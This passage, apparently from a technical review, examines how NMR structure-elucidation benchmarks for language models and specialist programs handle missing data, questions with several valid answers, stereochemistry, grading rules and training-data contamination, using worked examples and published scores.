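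The NMR-Challenge spectra would suit a more direct test, because the originals still contain their solvent and impurity signals. A tester could give one language model the same 115 problems as cleaned tables, as tables with every peak left in, as tables with crowded regions reduced to "m", and as images. Compared with the score on the cleaned tables, a drop on the second version would measure the effect of unwanted peaks, and a drop on the third would measure the effect of losing splitting patterns. The images would add the difficulty of reading a curve. All four versions would use the same measured shifts, so simulator errors could not explain any of the differences.

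## Missing information and questions with more than one answer

Even an accurate peak list without overlapping signals may not contain enough evidence to identify a molecule. An information gap is evidence that a solver needs to identify a single structure but the question leaves out. When a question has such a gap, several structures fit the data but the answer key usually lists only one, so a grader can mark a model wrong even though its reasoning was sound.

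### When data single out one structure

A measured spectrum identifies one structure when the spectrum of every other candidate would differ from it by more than the likely error. This becomes harder as the number of candidates grows. *Pushing the limits of one-dimensional NMR spectroscopy for automated structure elucidation* gives estimates of about 10¹⁵ possible molecules with 20 heavy atoms and 10³⁷ with 40. Knowing the formula rules out most of them, leaving only isomers (molecules with the same formula).

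Many isomers can still be left. Lemm, von Rudorff and von Lilienfeld (2023), in *Impact of noise on inverse design*, assembled nearly 57,000 isomers of C7H10O2, a formula with only nine heavy atoms. They ranked candidates by the squared distance between two sorted lists of shifts,

d = Σ (δ_query − δ_candidate)²

where the sum runs over the signals. With carbon shifts predicted to within 2 ppm on average, the right isomer came first for 64% of the queries. Using hydrogen and carbon shifts together brought the success rate to as much as 90%. Errors in the query itself also mattered. An average error of 2 ppm in its carbon shifts, or 0.15 ppm in its hydrogen shifts, roughly halved the accuracy of the best predictor.

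Lemm and colleagues computed all their spectra and compared only shifts, not splitting patterns, so a chemist would have more information than they used. But the result shows that whether a question has a unique answer depends partly on the solver, because only someone who can predict the difference between two isomers' slightly different spectra can tell the isomers apart.

### The C9H8O3S question

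MolQuest's C9H8O3S question lists four hydrogen signals and seven carbon signals. Han and colleagues print the question without its answer, but one can derive a structure from the data.

| Signal | Shift (ppm) | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| ¹H, multiplet, 2H | 7.62–7.66 | ring positions 2 and 6 |
| ¹H, triplet of triplets, 1H | 7.57 | ring position 4 |
| ¹H, multiplet, 2H | 7.43–7.48 | ring positions 3 and 5 |
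| ¹H, singlet, 3H | 4.09 | OCH3 |
| ¹³C | 133.01, 131.96, 128.88 | ring carbons that carry hydrogen |
| ¹³C | 117.24 | ring carbon that carries the substituent |
| ¹³C | 91.32, 78.87 | carbon–carbon triple bond |
| ¹³C | 58.07 | OCH3 |

The degree of unsaturation is (18 + 2 − 8) / 2 = 6. A benzene ring accounts for four, and the triple bond for the other two. The sum treats sulfur as forming two bonds, so it ignores the S=O bonds of a sulfonyl group, SO2. The ring, the triple bond and the OCH3 use up C9H8O, which leaves one sulfur and two oxygens. Two ways of joining these parts are

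- C6H5–C≡C–S(=O)2–O–CH3, methyl phenylethynylsulfonate
- C6H5–S(=O)2–C≡C–O–CH3, an isomer with the sulfonyl group on the ring

Both compounds would give seven carbon signals and four hydrogen signals with the same areas. The carbon signal at 117.24 ppm distinguishes them, because a ring carbon bonded to a triple bond usually appears near 120 ppm and one bonded to a sulfonyl group near 140 ppm. The data therefore fit methyl phenylethynylsulfonate.

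Without the formula, the last part of this argument fails. Hydrogen and carbon NMR record only hydrogen and carbon nuclei, so the sulfur and the three oxygens give no signals. The methyl shift suggests one oxygen, but the peak lists don't show how many atoms lie between that oxygen and the triple bond. For example, C6H5–C≡C–S(=O)–O–CH3 has one oxygen fewer and would give the same number of signals, with the same areas. To tell the two compounds apart, a solver would have to know how much one oxygen on sulfur moves the neighbouring shifts. An infrared spectrum would help because sulfonates absorb strongly at characteristic frequencies, but the infrared field in this record is empty.

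To create this gap, a developer would have to delete both the formula field and the ion's formula in the high-resolution mass line. That line gives the ion as C9H12NO3S, [M+NH4]+, so a solver could subtract the ammonium (NH4) and recover the compound's formula, C9H8O3S. Preferably, the developer would also delete the calculated mass, leaving only the measured value of 214.0531. The solver would then have roughly what a mass spectrometer provides, and would have to work out which formulas fit.

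### Withholding the formula

In 2025, Sharlin and colleagues tested how supplying the formula affects models' performance on the 115 NMR-Challenge problems. In the main experiment, they gave seven models hydrogen data with and without the formula. They later added carbon data, with the formula supplied. The scores below are approximate percentages, averaged over prompts and settings.

| Model | ¹H, no formula | ¹H and formula | ¹H, ¹³C and formula |
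|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 25 | 75 | 79 |
| o3-mini | 16 | 68 | 72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 55 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 40 | 42 |
| o1-mini | 4 | 30 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 26 | 29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 12 | 13 |

The first two columns differ in two ways. When Sharlin and colleagues withheld the formula, they also rescaled the peak areas so that the smallest was 1, because the original areas would have revealed the hydrogen counts. For ethyl acetate, areas of 3.0, 2.05 and 3.02 became 1.46, 1 and 1.47. The precaution was sensible, but it means that o1's 50-point drop reflects the loss of both the formula and the hydrogen counts. A third condition, with the formula withheld and the original areas kept, would separate the two effects.

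Some of the questions probably also stopped having a single answer. The educators behind the website designed each problem to have one solution for a user who sees the formula and both spectra. The answer to one problem is a bromophenol, a benzene ring with an OH and a bromine. Bromine gives no hydrogen signal, and the corresponding chlorophenol has a similar hydrogen spectrum, so a solver with neither the formula nor the carbon data has little basis for choosing between them. o1's 25% therefore doesn't measure how well it reasons about solvable problems. Scores fell most on the hardest problems, which could mean that the models reasoned worse or that more of those problems had become ambiguous.

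Carbon data raised scores by at most five points. Carbon spectra may be more useful than this suggests, because the models already had the formula and the extracted carbon tables included misleading atom counts, as in the ethyl acetate example. No run provided carbon data without the formula, when the data might have helped most.

A model can also be given the correct formula and fail to use it. For 60 of the 115 problems, GPT-4o's most common wrong answer had the wrong formula, even though the prompt supplied the right one and asked for an answer that matched it. For o1, this happened on 7 problems.

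All seven models are old by December 2026 standards, and no later study appears to have tested newer language models both with and without the formula. *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem*, from July 2026, supplies the formula in every run. The formula had a smaller effect on Yang and colleagues' specialist program, raising its accuracy from 31.68% to 42.81%.

### Hydrogens that do not appear

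Published lists of proton NMR signals often omit exchangeable hydrogens (those on oxygen, nitrogen or sulfur). Their signals may be too broad to see, and in heavy water they disappear because deuterium replaces the hydrogens.

A solver given the formula can compare its total with the list, notice the gap, and treat it as evidence of OH or NH groups, as o3-mini did in ChemIQ's C6H14N2O question. If the question omits the formula, the solver may not notice that anything is missing.

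Software that checks hydrogen counts has to allow for missing hydrogens, but a generous allowance weakens the check. The agent in *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* tolerates an error of one hydrogen, plus one possible exchangeable hydrogen for every nitrogen, oxygen and sulfur atom in the formula. In methyl phenylethynylsulfonate (C9H8O3S), all eight hydrogens are on carbon, yet this rule allows five to be missing. A better check would count the OH, NH and SH groups in the proposed structure.

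### How many structures fit real data?

Two-dimensional NMR supplies links between atoms, but these can still leave many candidate structures. Junker (2011), in *Theoretical NMR correlations based Structure Discussion*, used the program COCON to generate every structure that fits a given set of links. For three natural products, he compared the links reported from experiments with an ideal set of every link the known structure could produce over two or three bonds. The table shows how many structures fitted each set, before and after he specified each atom's type.

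| Compound | Ideal links | Measured links | Ideal, atom types fixed | Measured, atom types fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascomycin | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Oroidin | 16 | 252,566 | 1 | 1,486 |
| Aflatoxin B1 | 1,048 | 1,932 | 55 | 108 |

Molecular size is a poor guide to ambiguity, as with ascomycin, which has 43 carbons, and aflatoxin B1, which has only 17. Molecules with few hydrogens are harder because links start from hydrogens, so a region without any barely shows up in the data.

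ChemIQ's simulated C19H19N3O3 question provides a complete HMBC list, like Junker's ideal data. For oroidin, the links missing from the real experiments increased the number of possible structures from 16 to more than 250,000. A model could therefore solve the simulated question by following a complete set of links but be unable to handle an incomplete set.

These counts overstate the final ambiguity because COCON makes only rough use of chemical shifts. For aflatoxin B1, excluding a few implausible groups of atoms reduced the 108 candidates to 58. Junker then predicted the carbon shifts of the flat structures among the candidates. The predicted shifts for the correct structure differed from the measured ones by a total of 56 ppm over its 17 carbons, compared with 116 ppm for the next-best structure.

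Chemical shifts do not always show which structure is correct. *Sampling CASE Application for the Quality Control of Published Natural Product Structures* (Moreira and Junker, 2021) examined ten natural products from the literature. For each of nine, between 2 and 25 structures fitted even the ideal links. For the tenth, a sulfate ester, one structure fitted the ideal links and four fitted the measured ones. These four differed only in the position of the sulfate group, and the carbon shifts clearly supported the published structure. But for another compound, berkeleyamide D, two shift-prediction programs favoured different structures.

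Ambiguity of this kind has led chemists to publish wrong structures. In 2000, a group published a structure for the fungal compound TAEMC161, but later work identified the compound as viridiol, which was already known. Moreira and Junker found that viridiol's ideal links also fit the mistaken structure. An authentic item built from the original paper would have had a wrong answer key, and the links in the question could not have exposed the error.

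In *Gentiana capitata Buch.–Ham. ex D.Don Cell Suspension Culture*, a study of a plant compound, software generated 197,109 structures from the formula and the one- and two-dimensional spectra and stored 484. The best two candidates were almost tied on one measure of shift error, at 5.089 and 5.103, but further apart on a second, at 1.359 and 1.751. Smaller molecules are often easier to identify. *Structure Identification of Novel Compounds* describes a method that lists every isomer of a formula, discards those without the right functional groups and compares the rest with computed carbon shifts. The method identified all five test compounds, which had 11 to 15 heavy atoms.

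### Stereochemistry

Even a good spectrum can lack the information needed to tell two molecules apart. Enantiomers are molecules that are mirror images, like left and right hands, and their NMR spectra are identical in an ordinary solvent. *Studying Metabolism by NMR-Based Metabolomics* notes that chemists must first use a chiral agent, a substance that is itself "handed", to distinguish them. According to *Enhancing Peak Assignment in 13C NMR Spectroscopy* (2023), diastereomers, which are stereoisomers that are not mirror images, and cis–trans isomers do have different spectra.

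If an answer key specifies one enantiomer and the question supplies only ordinary spectra, even a perfect solver has to guess between the two mirror-image forms. If 40% of a benchmark's keys were like this, the solver would guess about half of them correctly, for an expected score of about 80%. MolQuest includes molecules with chiral centres and requires an exact match, but Han and colleagues do not report how many keys specify an enantiomer or whether the grader ignores the distinction. One of the simulated instruments returns optical rotation, the angle by which a sample turns polarised light. This measurement usually identifies an enantiomer only if the solver has a reference value, which is unlikely for a new compound.

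Graders differ on whether to count stereochemical errors. Kamber ignored stereochemistry in the Anthropic tests because one-dimensional NMR cannot determine absolute configuration. *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* counts every stereochemical error as a failure, on the grounds that chemists can distinguish enantiomers in chiral solvents. That method does not help an agent whose spectra came from ordinary solvents.

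Whether the grader ignores stereochemistry can change a score a great deal. *A large-scale foundation model enables simulation-to-real adaptation* (2026) reports results for UltraNMR, a specialist program, when it was not given the formula. On NMRGym, its top-1 accuracy was 7.77% when the grader ignored stereochemistry and 3.82% when it did not. On data from NMRShiftDB, the figures were 21.05% and 18.36%.

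Ignoring stereochemistry entirely is too lenient, because it also accepts errors that the spectrum could have ruled out. Coupling constants, for instance, often show whether two hydrogens are on the same side of a double bond. The fairest rule for ordinary NMR would accept the reference or its mirror image and reject all other stereoisomers. Software can produce the mirror image by inverting every chiral centre in the reference.

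### Starting materials in the Anthropic test

A question can also omit what the chemist knew about the reaction. In the structure-elucidation part of the Anthropic report, Claude Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each of 15 published targets and could return up to three ranked structures per attempt. It received one-dimensional NMR and high-resolution mass data for every target, and starting materials only for the seven more complex ones.

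| Targets | Starting materials supplied | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 simpler | No | 24 of 24 |
| 7 more complex | Yes | 18 of 21 |

Kamber provided the starting materials for the harder targets, so the results cannot show the separate effects of difficulty and added information. Success was 100% without the starting materials and 86% with them, but this difference is not evidence that they reduced success. The results also cannot show that the harder targets required the starting materials, because the report gives no scores for those targets without them.

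The sample is also small. Three attempts at one molecule are not independent tests, and a model that solves 70% of simple targets would still solve eight out of eight about 6% of the time. Kamber does not specify whether the correct structure had to be ranked first or only to appear among the three candidates to count as a success.

*Context-Aware Automated NMR Structure Elucidation*, published in November 2026, reports a controlled comparison of a specialist model with and without precursors, on the same set of about 200,000 molecules with simulated spectra. Supplying precursors one reaction step from the target raised top-1 accuracy from 38.9% to 85.4%.

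In the same study, a model trained on precursors alone, with no spectra, had the right structure among its first 15 predictions for about 86% of the molecules, compared with 60.4% for spectra alone and 95.4% for both together. Precursors one step away therefore reveal much of the answer, although this setup favours them, since software derived them by working backwards from the target and the model learned from the same kind of output. Opus 4.7 may also have been able to solve some of the seven complex targets in the Anthropic test by predicting the reaction product and ignoring the spectra. Running all 15 targets with spectra only, starting materials only, and both would show how many.

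### MolQuest's interactive mode

In MolQuest's interactive mode, the model starts with only a sample number and requests data through 14 simulated instruments. Ten return measurements from the published record, such as NMR, infrared and mass spectra, a melting point or an optical rotation. The other four list the available data, give the molecular weight or formula, and calculate the degree of unsaturation. The prompt warns that each request costs time and money and advises the model to make one request at a time, but the number of requests is unlimited. The model can stop requesting data at any point, then submits one structure and states its confidence in it.

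Han and colleagues compared this with a static mode that supplies all the data at once. The table gives the accuracy of eight of the 12 models they tested.

| Model | Static (%) | Interactive (%) | Change (points) | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | 4.72 | 15.28 | +10.56 | 4.99 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.66 | 11.32 | +5.66 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.36 | 11.70 | +4.34 | 3.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.13 | 51.51 | +0.38 | 4.70 |
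| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.08 | 48.30 | −3.78 | 4.81 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 20.38 | 16.60 | −3.78 | 4.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.19 | 22.08 | −8.11 | 4.51 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20.57 | 11.32 | −9.25 | 3.93 |

Across all 12 models, the average change was only −0.3 points, so the interactive mode was not harder overall. Scores rose for some models and fell for others.

Qwen3 Max did better when it had to request its data than in the static mode, which gave it everything, probably because the prompts differed. The interactive prompt includes instructions to work from the formula to the degree of unsaturation to the spectra and to reason after each result, while the static prompt includes only a request for the answer in a fixed format. Qwen3 Max matched the given formula in only 13.68% of its valid static answers, but in 47.95% of its interactive ones, which suggests that it was barely checking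 its static answers. Han and colleagues also think that the separate steps helped its reasoning.

The two versions of DeepSeek V3.2 fit this explanation. The ordinary version gained 5.66 points, while the Thinking version, which reasons at length before it replies, lost 3.78. A model that already reasons step by step has less to gain from a prompt that imposes steps, and its score can still fall if it stops too early. Han and colleagues attribute Kimi K2 Thinking's low number of rounds to premature answers. But few rounds alone cannot explain a lower score, because GPT-5.2 used even fewer and improved.

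The comparison therefore mixes the effect of missing data with the effect of a different prompt. To separate them, a tester could record what each model requested before answering, then supply only those data in a single static prompt. Any difference from the score on the full static prompt would be due to the data the model never requested.

### Is withholding data the same as lacking them?

A model that answers in interactive mode without requesting the carbon spectrum lacks information it could have requested, so it has failed at planning. In the NMR-Challenge runs without a formula, models could not have obtained the formula by asking, so those runs tested how models reason when evidence is unavailable. A benchmark that reported both cases as "incomplete information" would combine results for two different skills.

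Laboratory work involves both kinds of gap, but a chemist has options that MolQuest does not offer, such as running two-dimensional NMR or asking what went into the reaction. For C9H8O3S, a model that sensibly requests an infrared spectrum to confirm the sulfonyl group gets nothing, because the record has none. This gap in the record is real, but the chemists who had the sample could have measured the spectrum in minutes.

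Data that a developer removes from a complete record can also leave traces in other fields, as the ion's formula does in the mass line. Simulating a gap therefore requires searching every remaining field for the same information in another form.

### Grading questions that have several answers

The simplest remedy is to remove ambiguous questions. This is easier with synthetic items because developers can run the simulator on rival structures and discard any question where a rival gives nearly the same peak list. For authentic items, nobody has measured most of the rivals, so developers have to rely on predicted spectra, which contain errors. Sharlin and colleagues warn that anyone who generates harder spectra will need to avoid questions with more than one answer.

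Removing every ambiguous question would also make a benchmark less like laboratory work, where researchers have to recognise when the evidence is insufficient. Developers can keep such questions and grade them in several ways.

| Method | What earns credit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted set | Any structure that fits the data | Someone has to find all the structures that fit |
| Ranked candidates | The reference anywhere in a short list | Rewards hedging on questions with one answer |
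| Credit for "unknown" | Declining to answer | Can reward a model for avoiding hard questions |

A set of accepted answers is the most accurate method when the alternatives are easy to define, as with two enantiomers. For other isomers, the developer has to decide how closely a predicted spectrum must match. If the limit is too strict, prediction errors may exclude the true structure, and if it is too loose, the set will contain structures that a good chemist could rule out.

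Ranked lists avoid that decision. If two structures fit equally well, a solver that names both will always succeed under top-2 scoring, but only half the time under top-1. But the length of the list affects the score. The specialist model in *Pushing the limits of one-dimensional NMR spectroscopy for automated structure elucidation* had the right molecule among 15 candidates for 60.4% of its simulated test set, but its single choice from the 15 was right for 48.3%. The higher figure might matter to a chemist who can test candidates, and the lower to one who needs a single answer. MolQuest accepts one structure, the Anthropic test up to three, and the agent in *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* returns ten, so their headline scores are comparable only if all three count just the first choice.

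MolQuest instructs models to answer "UNKNOWN" if the data are insufficient, but its accuracy score gives that reply zero, the same as a wrong structure, so guessing can only raise a model's score. An "UNKNOWN" could also be mistaken for a technical failure, because it is not a valid SMILES string. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking gave valid strings for only 56.79% of the static questions, and Han and colleagues do not separate refusals from malformed answers. The model's formula agreement, 81.73%, is higher than its validity rate, so the calculation must exclude invalid answers, including any "UNKNOWN" replies.

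Partial credit for answering "unknown" would change the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "unknown" c points, a model gets the highest expected score by answering only when its chance of being right is greater than c. With c = 0.3, it should still guess between two equally likely enantiomers, where its chance is 0.5, but not among ten equally likely isomers, where its chance is 0.1. However, a weak model could score 30% by answering "unknown" to every question.

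Developers can avoid this by writing two versions of the question for each molecule and giving credit for "unknown" only where the data are insufficient. For C9H8O3S, one version would contain the full record and the other only the hydrogen and carbon peaks. A model would earn full marks on the first version by naming methyl phenylethynylsulfonate. On the second, it would earn them by identifying the phenyl ring, the triple bond and the OCH3 and stating that the peaks do not show what connects them.

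## Memorised answers and leaked test data

A language model can name the right molecule without interpreting the spectra if its training data contained the answer. Researchers call this contamination. Authentic items are especially prone to it because chemists have usually published the measurements and the structure together before anyone writes the question.

### What a model could remember

The data in MolQuest's C9H8O3S question fit methyl phenylethynylsulfonate. If a model had trained on the supporting information behind the question, the compound's name would have appeared next to the peak list in its training data. Given the same shifts, the model might then complete the record from memory, without using any chemistry.

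The model might instead have learned only that a compound exists. Few well-known molecules share a formula, so the formula alone can be enough to guess the compound. C4H8O2 suggests ethyl acetate to a chemist even without a spectrum, and a model that guessed ethyl acetate from the formula would be right about the worked example from NMR-Challenge.

The model's training data might also include close relatives of the test compound. Chemists who develop a reaction usually try it on a series of similar starting materials and report every product. A model trained on data for the same sulfonate with an extra methyl group on the ring could predict roughly where the triple-bond carbons and the OCH3 group appear in the spectrum.

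Familiarity with a compound class is a legitimate skill, since chemists also solve spectra by comparison with compounds they know. It undermines only the claim that a model can work out an unfamiliar kind of structure by reasoning. Recalling exact records is much less useful in a laboratory, because a new compound has no record.

### How much leaked answers can help

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists copied benchmark files, teaching materials and solution write-ups among the ways test questions enter training data. Such leaks are common. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large text collections, reports that one training collection contained 32.6% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Newer benchmarks were absent from older collections but gradually appeared in later ones.

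*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect by deliberately contaminating a small model. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks, mostly in mathematics but including the graduate-level science test GPQA. Contamination raised the average score from 42.5% to 53.3%. The contaminated model still failed almost half of the questions, so a mediocre score does not prove that a test is clean.

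### Well-known and obscure compounds

The most direct evidence from chemistry concerns tandem mass spectrometry, which breaks a compound into charged fragments and records their masses. *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Asher, Stienstra and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on the molecular formulas and measured spectra of 100 compounds. Half had a common name and at least 100 linked PubMed records, while the other half had only a systematic name and no linked records. The researchers paired the compounds by mass and number of fragment peaks, and where possible by ion type and instrument, so that neither half had easier spectra.

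They also ran three specialist programs that generate structures from spectra. The table shows how often each solver's first answer was correct, ignoring stereochemistry.

| Solver | Well documented (%) | Undocumented (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, no tools | 52 | 2 |
| FRIGID | 24 | 6 |
| MS-GPT | 48 | 18 |
| LSM-GEN | 60 | 32 |

The programs' successes show that the spectra of undocumented compounds contained usable evidence. But the programs also did worse on these compounds, so the language model's memory cannot be the only cause of the gap. Asher and colleagues suggest that well-documented compounds have closer relatives in the programs' training data. The median similarity to the nearest relative was 0.90 for well-documented compounds and 0.82 for the others.

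For 31 of the 100 compounds, the PubChem page lists the strongest peaks of a fragment spectrum. Opus 5 identified 61% of these compounds and 12% of the rest, while the specialist programs did about equally well on both groups. Among the well-documented compounds alone, Opus 5 identified 72% of those with a listed spectrum and 32% of those without. These percentages imply that the one undocumented compound it identified was among the six with a spectrum on PubChem, so it identified none of the 44 without one.

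Asher and colleagues conclude that language models without tools are "retrieval engines", which somewhat overstates the case. When a specialist program's candidates included the right structure, the same model ranked it first for 67–95% of the undocumented compounds. It could therefore weigh evidence about structures it was unlikely to remember, and its main difficulty was proposing them. Without tools, it also used up its token budget before answering for 54% of the undocumented compounds. A run with the formula but no spectrum would show how many of its 26 correct answers on well-documented compounds needed the spectrum. The researchers all work for Matterworks, the company that developed LSM-GEN, so they have an interest in showing that specialist tools are necessary.

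These results may not carry over to NMR. A solver can use general rules to work out a structure from chemical shifts, whereas fragmentation often involves rearrangements that are harder to work backwards from. Testers could settle this by repeating the experiment with matched NMR spectra of well-known and obscure compounds.

### Old data that models did not memorise

A dataset can be public for years without a model memorising it. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, tested nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families on three datasets that predate 2018. They asked for each molecule's value without giving examples, and checked how many digits were right. When the first digit is right, the second should also be right about one time in ten if the model is only estimating, and nearly always if it has memorised the value.

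| Data | First three digits right (%) | Second digit right, given the first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Solubility, 1,128 compounds | 0.33 | 10.8 |
| Lipophilicity, 4,200 compounds | 0.33 | 11.6 |
| Atomization energy, 6,834 compounds | 0.16 | 17.8 |
| Antiviral potency, published after the training cutoff | 0.13 | 9.3 |
| 41 atomic weights | 95–100 | 99.9 |
| 45 boiling points from Wikipedia | 16–78 | 81.7 |

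Results on the old datasets resemble those on the dataset the models could not have been trained on, and differ greatly from those on the atomic weights. Yet the models' solubility estimates had a median correlation of 0.78 with the measured values, so the models had learned the general relationship without memorising the exact entries. Busch and colleagues note that they cannot rule out approximate recall. The contrast with atomic weights suggests that memorisation depends more on how often a value is repeated than on how old it is, which would make ethyl acetate a much greater risk than an obscure compound in an old SI file.

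Busch and colleagues also tested for recall by disguising the data. They reversed and rescaled the values, hid the property's name and replaced the characters in the SMILES strings. Stronger models still recalled the data after rescaling when the property was named, but recall fell to about chance when all three disguises were in place. Nobody can disguise an NMR question in this way, because the shifts that might trigger recall are also the evidence needed to answer it.

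### Recent publication dates

The usual defence is to take compounds from papers published after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Han and colleagues use this defence for MolQuest but describe the dates inconsistently. They date over half of the test cases to after 2025 in the introduction, call all 530 "post-2025" when describing the experiments, and give the range as 2025–2026 in an appendix. Perhaps all the papers date from 2025 or 2026 and "post-2025" is loose wording. But the introduction could also mean that the remaining cases, up to 264, come from earlier papers.

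Han and colleagues do not give the training cutoffs of the 12 models or report a test for contamination, and the records they print have no publication dates. Users therefore can't tell which questions were new to a given model. The two highest scorers, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, were among the newest models tested, but recent training alone does not explain the ranking, because GPT-5.2 was also among the newest and did poorly.

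Even a correct publication date offers limited protection against leaked data. Chemists often post a preprint months before the journal article appears, so a model may have seen the data even if its training data ended before the journal's date. The protection also expires as new models are trained. A compound published in mid-2025 was new to a model whose training data ended that January, but may be in the training data of models released in late 2026. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that people quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories and forums, which makes them hard to exclude from later training.

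MolQuest uses only newly made compounds, which makes it less likely that a model has memorised the exact records, but the model may still have seen closely related compounds. The restriction also relies on the original authors' claims that their compounds are new. The pipeline could partly check these claims, because it looks up compound names in PubChem. A match normally means that the compound was already in a public database, although the entry might come from the new paper itself.

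Anthropic's *Making Claude a chemist* (2026), the post that accompanies Kamber's report, likewise says that the preprints appeared after the models' training cutoff. Three of the four preprints are from 2026, but Kamber gives only the year 2025 for the one on spirocyclic ketones. Neither document states the cutoff, so readers cannot check whether that preprint appeared after it. The compounds also belong to a few families, some of which include well-known compounds. For example, N-phenylmaleimide, a common reagent, is related to the maleimides in the set.

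Anthropic reports that on the densest targets, the model could keep going over the problem without settling on a structure unless it received the starting material. This is evidence against exact recall, because a model that had memorised those answers would probably not have needed the hint. The model solved the eight simpler targets every time, so those results provide no such evidence.

### Comparing questions from before and after the cutoff

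If contamination inflates scores, a model should do better on questions from before its training cutoff than on equally hard ones from after it. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) applied this test to 40 tasks in which AI agents try to rediscover published findings, mostly about language models. GPT-5 averaged 38.6 on medium tasks from before the cutoff and 31.7 on those from after it, but on hard tasks it averaged 18.2 before and 22.5 after. The researchers found no consistent advantage for older papers. However, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect because some groups were tiny. One has a reported spread of exactly zero, which suggests that it contains a single task.

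Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, used far more data and found a problem with the method itself. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers spread over 26 months, and tested eight models. Average accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher after the cutoff. When they tested three models on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the abstracts of 400 of the papers, accuracy as judged by a language model fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points after the cutoff. It fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points on a similar set built from an earlier benchmark's papers.

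Both sets of questions came from the same papers, so rewriting the questions had hidden the sign of contamination. To look for the cause, Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. A steady score across the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a reworded benchmark is uncontaminated.

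MolQuest's peak lists, much like the fill-in-the-blank questions, keep the text as the original authors typed it. If Han and colleagues released the publication dates, comparing a model's scores on lists published before and after its training cutoff could help show whether it had memorised them.

### New wording for old molecules

Sharlin and colleagues extracted the NMR-Challenge peaks again with Mnova, partly to reduce the risk that models would recall data memorised from the website. The new tables have a different layout, but ethyl acetate still has its quartet near 4.14 ppm, as in standard reference tables. The researchers put their data on GitHub, and their preprint is dated 13 August 2025, so later models may have trained on the new tables too.

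The paper's main text reports no contamination test, but o1's score fell 50 points when the formula was removed and the shifts were left unchanged. If o1 had mostly recognised the lists of shifts, its score should have fallen less. The result does not rule out a simpler shortcut, in which o1 uses the formula to recall a familiar compound. Running all 115 problems with the formula alone would measure how many o1 can solve this way.

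Simulated spectra make it harder for a model to recall an exact record. Runcie and colleagues simulated spectra for molecules from ZINC, a public database, so the peak lists were new text but the structures were already available. Some of ChemIQ's 46 smaller molecules are probably common enough for a model to guess from the formula. A developer could avoid known structures by inventing molecules that are in no database. This is much easier with synthetic items, since an authentic item would require someone to make the compound. The invented molecules would still contain familiar groups, and some might be unlike anything chemists work with.

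### Keeping relatives out of the training data

Developers of specialist programs can control which molecules the programs train on. A random split often puts closely related molecules in both the training and test sets, so a program may train on near-copies of the test molecules. Fang and colleagues instead split NMRGym by scaffold, meaning a molecule's rings and the chains that link them, without the side groups. All molecules with the same scaffold go into the same set.

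To measure the effect, they found the most similar training molecule for each of 1,000 test molecules. The table shows the share of test molecules whose most similar training molecule reaches each level of Tanimoto similarity.

| Similarity | Random split (%) | Scaffold split (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.2 | 93.4 |
| 0.4 | 94.7 | 72.5 |
| 0.5 | 83.9 | 47.3 |
| 0.6 | 71.4 | 27.7 |
| 0.7 | 53.8 | 13.4 |

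The scaffold split removes most of the very similar molecules, but almost half of the test molecules still have a neighbour in the training set with a similarity of 0.5 or above. Fang and colleagues' claim that the split strictly prevents leakage is therefore too strong. Scaffolds are a crude measure of similarity, because replacing one CH in a benzene ring with nitrogen creates a new scaffold even if a long side chain and most of its signals stay the same. The split also covers only NMRGym's own molecules, and one of the programs tested had already trained on about 50 million simulated examples, which could include the test scaffolds.

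Testers cannot apply such a split to a general language model. They would have to remove every molecule with a test scaffold from the training data and retrain the model, but the developers of leading models do not disclose those data, and testers receive a finished model. They also cannot calculate the percentages in the table, because they have no list of training molecules to compare with the test molecules.

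Searching public sources is only a partial substitute. *QCBench* (2025), a benchmark of quantitative chemistry problems, checked three public chemistry datasets for overlapping text. A match would reveal a possible leak, but finding none does little to rule out a leak through private training data. The PubMed counts that Asher and colleagues used have the same limitation, since a compound with no linked articles may still appear in a patent, a thesis or a supplementary information file.

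## Specialist models trained on simulated spectra and tested on measured ones

A specialist network is trained for a single task, in this case predicting molecular structures from spectra. Its developers choose the training data and usually describe them, so the effect of simulated data is easier to study than in a general language model. If a network trained only on simulated spectra does worse on measured ones, the difference between the two kinds of data is an obvious possible cause. But the measured test may have larger molecules, a different input format or stricter grading, which could also explain the drop.

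### ChefNMR's own tests

*Atomic Diffusion Models for Small Molecule Structure Elucidation from NMR Spectra* introduces ChefNMR, a diffusion model that requires a molecule's formula and its hydrogen and carbon spectra, which it reads as curves. It places the formula's atoms at random positions in space, then moves them step by step towards a molecule that fits the spectra. Other software works out the bonds from the final positions.

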